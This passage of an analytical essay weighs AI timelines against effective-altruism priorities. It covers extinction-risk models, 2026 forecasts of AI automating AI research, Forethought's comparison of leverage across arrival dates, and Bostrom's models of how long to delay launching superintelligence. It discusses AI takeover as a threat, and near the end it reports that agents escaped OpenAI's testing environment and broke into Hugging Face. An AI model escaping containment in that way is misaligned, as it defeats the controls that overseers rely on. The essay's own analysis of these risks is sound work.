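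MacAskill thought it much more likely that people had misjudged their own importance. They notice what is happening around them more than the distant past or future, and they have made this mistake before. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

He added that influence has tended to grow over time. An educated European in 1600 knew too little science and held too many mistaken moral beliefs to spend money well on behalf of the distant future, and people in 2400 may think the same of people today.

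He concluded that altruists who care about the distant future should generally invest, either financially or by recruiting more altruists, rather than buy nets. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that the starting odds depend on assuming that humanity survives and has a vast number of descendants, whereas people who call this century decisive usually do so because they fear that humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last, then the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about one in 77,000. That is still low, but it is 13 trillion times higher than one in a million trillion, which means that far weaker evidence could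 overcome it.

Mogensen also found a tension between the two arguments. If influence has been growing, people today are more influential than anyone before them, which is the kind of claim that the base rates are supposed to cast doubt on.

MacAskill has since changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned in detail about how things work had predicted Covid, solar power and AI progress better than people who expected broad historical trends to continue. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment is taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

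Base rates are still a good reason to demand strong evidence for such a dramatic claim, but they cannot replace looking at the evidence. Advice to invest for centuries also looks much worse if transformative AI may arrive within a decade. A donor who followed it would miss the chance to influence the transition, and nobody knows whether a charitable fund would still have legal protection, or any use, afterwards.

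### Thorstad's result

Many people who prioritize AI think that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable because the future could be so long. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is in tension with their belief that the world is very dangerous, because greater danger means that humanity can expect a shorter future.

In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human life has a value *v*, and each century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

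*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

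*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but proportionally less of a future to save. Cutting the risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely gains only one century's worth. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point gains half a century's value when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth when it is 20%. Later centuries might be better than this one, but Thorstad shows that a persistently high risk still limits the total value.

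The result does not hold if risk is high now but falls sharply later, a pattern known as a "time of perils". Thorstad finds several arguments for such a fall unconvincing, but sets aside the argument most relevant here, which is that AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contrasts nuclear war, a danger humanity faces every year, with the arrival of superintelligence, which is more like a one-time danger. If humanity survives it, much of the danger may be over. The reply gives a personal judgement that there is perhaps a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

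Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the value of reducing risk this century. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will face a risk of only 0.01% per century afterwards. At that level of risk, its future would be worth about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would therefore gain about ten centuries (0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000). If the risk instead stayed at 20% every century, the same cut would gain a tenth of one century.

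Even if Thorstad is right about constant risk, AI safety work may still do more good than bed nets. Suppose that a century of human life is worth as much as saving ten billion lives, and that a million dollars of nets saves 200. Spending the million on AI safety would do more good if it removed more than one fifty-millionth of this century's extinction risk. If a billion dollars of safety work removed just 1% of the risk, each million would do 500 times as much good as the nets. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Thorstad gives donors a good reason not to assume that the size of the future settles the matter. Whether they should move money away from AI then depends on how much risk the work removes.

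### Splitting the effort

Many altruists are also unsure what matters morally. Someone might think it 60% likely that future people count as much as people alive now, and 40% likely that only existing people count. One approach is to weight each option's value under each view by the probability of that view, then choose the option with the highest total. The choice nearly always follows the view with the most at stake, so even a small probability that trillions of future lives count could determine where all the money goes.

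Another approach gives each view a share of the budget equal to its probability, so $400,000 of a million dollars would go to whatever is best for existing people. This stops one speculative view from taking everything, but the donor may end up funding work they expect to do less good. The $400,000 would not necessarily go to fighting malaria, because AI could also kill or save people now alive. Uncertainty about how much animals matter is a clearer reason to spend money outside AI, since few people who work on AI are trying to help animals.

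For a large funder, diminishing returns are a better reason to spread money. The first million dollars in a field usually funds the best projects, and later money funds weaker ones. Suppose doubling spending on AI work always does four times as much good as doubling spending on global health. The best split is then 80% to AI and 20% to health, because at that point the next dollar does equal good in either field. A funder the size of Coefficient Giving can move money towards such a split. A donor with one million dollars is too small to affect these returns much, and does the most good by giving all of it to whichever field is below its ideal share.

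A mixed portfolio also protects the movement as a whole against being wrong about timelines. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence but also wanted a range of work that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

MacAskill does not want the movement to go "all in" on AGI either. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years, even after companies have increased their spending as much as they can. The yearly chance of a breakthrough would then fall sharply. He plans to reassess his own focus after five years. If altruists had closed their malaria and animal charities by then, they would have to rebuild them from nothing.

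## How soon it may come, and which arrival dates to plan for

MacAskill plans to reassess his focus in five years, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right. This group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They meant it to illustrate how an early arrival might go, but in November 2026 they concluded that something like it would probably happen on the scenario's schedule.

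In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

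Some other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

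Ord's median of 2038 is later than all of these partly because he is forecasting a different event, when AI transforms the wider world. A company could replace its own researchers some time before medicine or energy research sped up. Ord also made his forecast earlier in 2026, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's view. Some disagreement remains, because Lifland and colleagues think replacing the researchers would quickly lead to the wider transformation.

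The group's own forecasts have moved a long way in one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its programmers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the three, then gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, they all thought 2027 likely.

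### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

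Lifland and colleagues combined this with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of work. If half of normal progress comes from adding chips and half from better algorithms, and chips keep arriving at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra's own range for this speedup in algorithms is two to three times.

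Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up researchers need to ten times. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

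This is strong evidence that something has changed at Anthropic, but it gives little indication of how much. METR's measure rose 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic did not publish has several plausible interpretations.

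OpenAI also reports faster research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

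Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on a new model. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

These reports can all be true. OpenAI measured how often agents finish tasks, whereas Google measured how fast its models improve. If agents did 46% of the work on a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its task figures because research has many other bottlenecks. Anthropic may also be further along than Google.

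Google's finding may already be out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, described recursive self-improvement in late November as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. A chief executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it counts against treating Google as proof that recursive self-improvement isn't happening.

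### Which forecasters were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

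Todd's own forecasts were faster than most but still too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

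If most forecasters have erred in the same direction, people should move their own estimates earlier. But Todd also notes that most of them expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and they were right. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so mistakes about test scores are weaker evidence about when it will arrive than about when a superhuman AI researcher will. The most aggressive forecasts have also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

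Together, this evidence makes arrival in the next few years a serious possibility, but it does not rule out the 2030s or 2040s. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure, so future tests may not settle the question quickly.

### Why the likeliest date may not be the one to plan for

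An altruist also has to consider leverage, which is how much good the work would do if a given arrival date is right. The expected impact of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by that leverage. A date with a 10% chance deserves more effort than one with a 40% chance if the same effort would do more than four times as much good in the 10% case.

Many people think leverage is highest on short timelines, because few others are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is greater. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) examines this view by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research.

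If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. Better software will probably drive a very fast rise in capabilities, in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI. The AI safety community will be fairly rich but won't have time to spend most of its money usefully.

By the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China could be ahead, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. AI as capable as today's will have been spreading through the economy for a decade, and governments will be more used to it. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after research is automated will probably be slower, and the safety community will have had almost two more decades to learn and grow.

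Forethought then separates preventing AI takeover from improving the future that follows, for example by making coups harder. MacAskill similarly separates surviving from flourishing. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from preventing takeover is *V* times the increase in *p*, and the gain from improving the future is *p* times the increase in *V*.

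Preventing AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better, and the value of that future, *V*, may depend on when AI arrives. The usual argument for planning around short timelines leaves this out, because it is based only on how much people can raise *p*, the chance of avoiding takeover.

Two people at Forethought estimated *V* separately. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in a near-best future, and that humanity reaches one only if it avoids four kinds of failure. The table shows the first person's estimate of the chance that humanity avoids each failure, given that it avoids those listed above it.

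| Avoiding | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Leaders whose values would never become good enough | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Failures of moral reflection or of compromise between values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product of the four (*V*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

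The second person was far more pessimistic about values and got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both nevertheless ranked 2035 first. It beat 2027 by 29% in the first estimate and 54% in the second, which Forethought rounds to 30–50%. The main problem with 2027 is that very fast progress could help a few people seize power. The main problem with 2045 is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (Forethought gives 0.14 for the first person's 2045 figure, but the four percentages multiply to 0.16, so it overstates the advantage of 2035 over 2045 there.)

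The exact numbers deserve little weight, since the estimators call many of them guesses and admit that on a different day they might have ranked short timelines first. They also assume that a future shaped by China would be worse, which many people would dispute. The idea that *V* can vary with the date is more robust than any of the estimates.

### Different answers for workers and funders

On these figures, someone trying to prevent takeover has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they can reduce the risk by 30–50% more there than on the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. If AI research is automated in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and nobody will have time to train many more.

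Large funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to hire and learn. With eight more years, they could build up gradually. If progress is also slower at the end, they might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while those systems are about as capable as people and still controllable. Forethought therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover focus on dates closer to 2035.

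This advice suits a funder with billions better than the donor with one million. A small organisation that needs three more employees can use a million dollars next month, even if the whole field would struggle to absorb ten billion.

Forethought gives a third answer to people who work on improving the future after humanity avoids takeover, tentatively advising them to plan for dates such as 2045. Their work is useful only if humanity does avoid takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if transformative AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing it. Forethought is unsure whether they could achieve more or less in that case, because they would understand their own problem better but would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

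### A worked example

Suppose a policy researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI automates its own research in 2027 (the short timeline), but by only 1 point if this happens in 2035 (the medium timeline). Suppose also that a future in which humanity avoids takeover is worth 1 on the short timeline and 1.4, the middle of Forethought's range, on the medium one. The researcher's leverage is then 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 on the short timeline and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 on the medium one.

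The two are nearly equal, so the choice depends on probability. These are three invented sets of beliefs:

| Chance of 2027 | Chance of 2035 | Expected impact of preparing for 2027 | Expected impact of preparing for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might hold beliefs like those in the first row and should prepare for 2027, while someone whose views are closer to Ord's might hold beliefs like those in the last row and should prepare for 2035. Forethought deliberately gave no probabilities in its note, so the November forecasts do not refute it. But anyone who accepts those forecasts needs a much larger difference in leverage to justify planning for 2035.

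The example also assumes that work aimed at one date is useless on the other. But a good method developed in 2027 for monitoring AI agents might still be useful in 2035, so a mistake about the date matters less.

### Ord's case for planning across many dates

Ord thinks people should adopt a broad probability distribution over arrival dates rather than side with short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. He points out that many supposed champions of short timelines also have broad distributions.

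In his essay for Forethought, he uses the forecast Kokotajlo held at the time for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% during later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being unprepared.

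Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse not to prepare. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear, because by then they will have time only for crude responses. Ord wants governments and universities to prepare much more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety are betting on one rather than just insuring against it.

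Toby Ord worries that people neglect projects that take years to produce results. He once decided against writing another book after *The Precipice* because he thought there was too little time. He now thinks this argument was weaker than it seemed. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he saw a one in five chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so the book would have kept 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

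The calculation is sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, a five-year project has to do more than twice as much good as a quick one to be worth choosing, and if the chance is 75%, it has to do more than four times as much.

Ord also describes how different the world could be by 2035. Other companies might lead AI development after a crash in AI shares, and unemployment might have changed the politics of AI. People who had warned of transformative AI arriving in 2027 might have lost their audience. The risk of losing an audience is a reason to give the public a range of dates, even when acting on an early one.

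### The reply that short timelines come first

Many people accept a broad distribution of arrival dates but think most of those who can help should act as if time were short. They have to do the urgent work now in case AI arrives early, and if it arrives late, they will still have time for the slower work. They also know more about the near future, since today's companies and training methods will probably still matter in 2027. A plan for 2045 has to allow for companies and methods that nobody has thought of yet.

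This is a good argument for work that people can postpone without losing much, such as a report on how a future treaty might work, but not for work that has to happen in sequence. A research field that starts in 2030 cannot have people with ten years' experience in 2035, however much money it receives. If Dafoe had waited for transformative AI to look close before founding the field of AI governance, governments would have far fewer experts to consult today.

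The case for urgency is also stronger for some people than for others. An experienced engineer at an AI company can do a great deal in 2027, but a first-year student can do very little by then and will have influence mainly if AI arrives later. The student should therefore prepare for longer timelines even if the AI Futures Project is probably right.

Given November's evidence, most people who can do useful work immediately should prioritize the next two or three years, but the movement as a whole should keep some slow projects going. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by the recent evidence, holds that a good plan doesn't assume more than those two or three years but has a fallback in case the crucial events come after 2027.

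### Choosing work to suit the date

Policy work inside AI companies suits short timelines best. An employee who persuades a company to monitor its agents more closely can have an effect within weeks, while today's leading companies are still ahead. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are valuable for the same reason. This influence may not last, because other companies or the Chinese or American government could be in charge by 2035.

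National legislation in the United States is worth pursuing on almost any timeline, since American companies lead now and may still lead in ten years. Forethought expects supporting candidates for state or junior national office to help mainly if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, when some of those candidates may have reached more powerful positions. Work on policy within China and in smaller countries also matters more the later AI arrives.

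The value of field-building depends heavily on how much time is left. Teenagers and university students recruited in 2026 would contribute little if transformative AI arrived in 2027, but they could be running research groups by 2035. Building an AI safety community in China is also slow, and it matters most if China takes the lead. Field-builders who expect an early arrival can instead retrain people who already have useful skills, such as experienced security engineers.

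If timelines are longer, saving gives resources time to grow and funders time to learn how to use them. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year in the past, and resources that grew at that rate would be two to six times as large after eight years. But money still unspent when the crucial decisions are over does no good. If a donor thinks there is a 50% chance of that, saving is better only if a dollar spent later, but in time, would do more than twice as much good as a dollar spent now.

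Where a donor keeps the savings also matters. Shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful on short timelines, because they are likely to rise if those companies build transformative AI soon. Over a longer wait, AI investment is more likely to crash and new competitors are more likely to emerge. A donor saving for 2035 who holds only AI shares could therefore lose the money if transformative AI arrives late, which is the scenario they were saving for.

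Career training involves a similar trade-off. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, so the degree mainly helps if transformative AI arrives after that. It can still be the right choice for someone with no other way to contribute. A trained researcher with a good job offer should usually take the job first, because they can return to study if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the next few years.

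## How long a delay is worth to people alive today

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom works out how long a delay to transformative AI would give people alive today the longest and best lives on average. He takes a person-affecting view, so he does not count future generations.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a heart patient who needs it. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how fast surgeons are improving and how much life the patient stands to gain. Opponents of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks that comparison is wrong because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die fairly soon without new medicine.

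### Launch now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people would live another 40 years on average, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

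If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

The 97% figure is a break-even point, not an acceptable level of risk. Bostrom has said that calling it acceptable would be highly misleading because this first model leaves out so much. But the paper's abstract makes this mistake easy by describing even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

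One reader noticed that, according to a footnote, the launch risk can also represent the share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% slightly more than 1,400 years of life each, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected results are identical. The distinction is fair, but the example shows that people do not judge such choices by average lifespan alone.

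Comparing launching now with never launching also leaves out the option of waiting. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, launching today would be much worse than waiting, even though a 90% risk is below the break-even point.

### When to stop waiting

The second model allows a launch at any time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). Safety research makes the launch risk *p* fall exponentially at rate *k*. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

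Suppose everyone waits a short time *dt* longer. This changes a person's expected lifespan in three ways:

- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds *dt*.
- The launch risk falls by *kp* *dt*. Surviving the launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so this adds *kp* *dt*/*m*₁.
- The person has a chance *m*₀ *dt* of dying during the wait and missing a future worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years, which subtracts *m*₀(1 − *p*) *dt*/*m*₁.

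Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the launch threshold:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

People should launch once the risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. If safety research makes no progress, *k* is zero and the threshold is 97%, as in the first model.

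Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to get there. If it falls by 50% a year, the threshold is only 3.4%, but the risk reaches it in 3.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, the threshold is 69.3%. The risk is already below that, so people should launch immediately. These answers match the ones that Bostrom reports. The table gives more of his results:

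| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader found the error, and his formula confirms the higher number.)

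Both fast and slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer would barely reduce it. Slow progress means that another year makes the launch hardly any safer, while 2.5% of people die during that year. The longest waits are worthwhile when progress is moderate. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

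People with opposite views about AI can therefore use the same formula. Barnett, who thinks the risk is low and that delay would barely reduce it, would launch immediately. Someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares might put the risk at 99% and expect it to fall by 1% a year. That person would wait more than 35 years, even if they cared only about people now alive. The disagreement is mostly about the values of *p* and *k*, which nobody has measured.

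### The cost of waiting too long

The exact launch date matters less than the precise figures suggest. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting the ideal 9.4 years gives them about 910, and waiting 20 years gives them about 813. Any delay of up to about 27 years is better than none. On these assumptions, when the right date is uncertain, launching much too early is a greater concern than launching a few years late.

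The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. The actual rate is about 0.76%, based on the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, because death rates are low for most of life before rising steeply, and much of the world's population is young.

If *m*₀ is 0.76% instead of 2.5%, the threshold in the same example falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait rises from 9.4 to 20 years. This overcorrects, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age. The right answer lies between the two, so Bostrom's method supports longer delays than his tables show. The more complicated models also start from 2.5%.

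### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the 2900s the same weight as next year. Some people care less about benefits that come later, even when they are sure to receive them. If they discount the future at a yearly rate *ρ*, the launch threshold falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *k*), so they wait longer.

Even modest discounting greatly changes the first model's result. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%, because the centuries at the end of a very long life account for most of the 97%.

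Life after a successful launch might also be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch. Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining years and tails killed them immediately, so he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The table adds these changes one at a time, for a starting risk of 50%:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
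|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discounting added | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion added | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future changes the best wait little when safety research is quick, but when research is slow, it can change the best choice for people alive today from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. That is a large change to base on a preference that people may not be able to state to within a few percentage points.

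The best wait is shorter if life after launch would be better, but this effect has a limit. With 3% discounting and risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait falls to 4.1 years if that life is ten times as good as today's, and only to about 3.6 years if it is infinitely good. A better life after launch gives people more reason to hurry, but also more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it.

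A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. If AI only lengthens life, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5, because distant centuries count for less. If AI also makes life twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

Bostrom assumes mild risk aversion. He takes the value of a lifespan to be proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of the 35 times that risk neutrality implies. Someone with these preferences would give up a certain 40 years for a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse. Researchers based the estimate on choices about lives of ordinary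 length, and nobody knows whether it applies to lives lasting centuries.

### The old, the young and the worst-off

The average obscures a conflict between people of different ages, because no single launch date is best for both old and young. A person of about 80 with ten years left has a yearly death rate of about 10%. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this person's threshold is 48%, so the best wait is only about four months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. This person has almost no safety to gain from a launch this year and can wait while the risk keeps falling, at least until age begins to raise their death rate.

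Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. Sick and very old people have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so poor people also tend to benefit from an earlier launch.

This depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, an 80-year-old has already had a full life, and the real tragedy is for a child to die before reaching 70. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects it because old age is often unpleasant for reasons that better medicine could remove, such as pain, illness and the loss of friends. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most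 one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not settle whether they may expose children to a large risk of death to live longer. A child who dies in a failed launch loses about 70 years of life they would probably have had without it, and a person can care about that loss without thinking that old people's lives are worthless.

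### A short pause once the system exists

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. But Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to test, so he also models progress that is rapid at that point and then slows as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Developers then pause before deployment, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The calculation includes discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion. The best pause is about four months if the risk today is 5%, nine months if it is 20% and 16 months if it is 50%.

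Those 16 months cut the remaining risk by almost half, whereas the same delay before the system existed would cut it by only about 6%. So a short pause once the system exists can be worth more than an equal delay earlier.

If people could also choose when AGI arrived, speeding up would often be best in the model. In the same scenario, with a 50% risk today, the best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 16 months. The risk at launch would then be about 26%, compared with about 20% if people did not accelerate and launched five years later. So "swift to harbor, slow to berth" can mean accepting a higher chance of catastrophe so that fewer people die before launch.

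Bostrom chose the size of the burst for illustration, and the conclusion depends on it. He also assumes that a system is harmless until its developers deploy it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still inside OpenAI's testing environment when they escaped. If a far more capable system could do the same, much of the danger would come during the pause, and rushing to build the system to study it would be much less attractive. The case for a late pause would still be good if developers could first show that they could contain the system.

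### Letting tests decide

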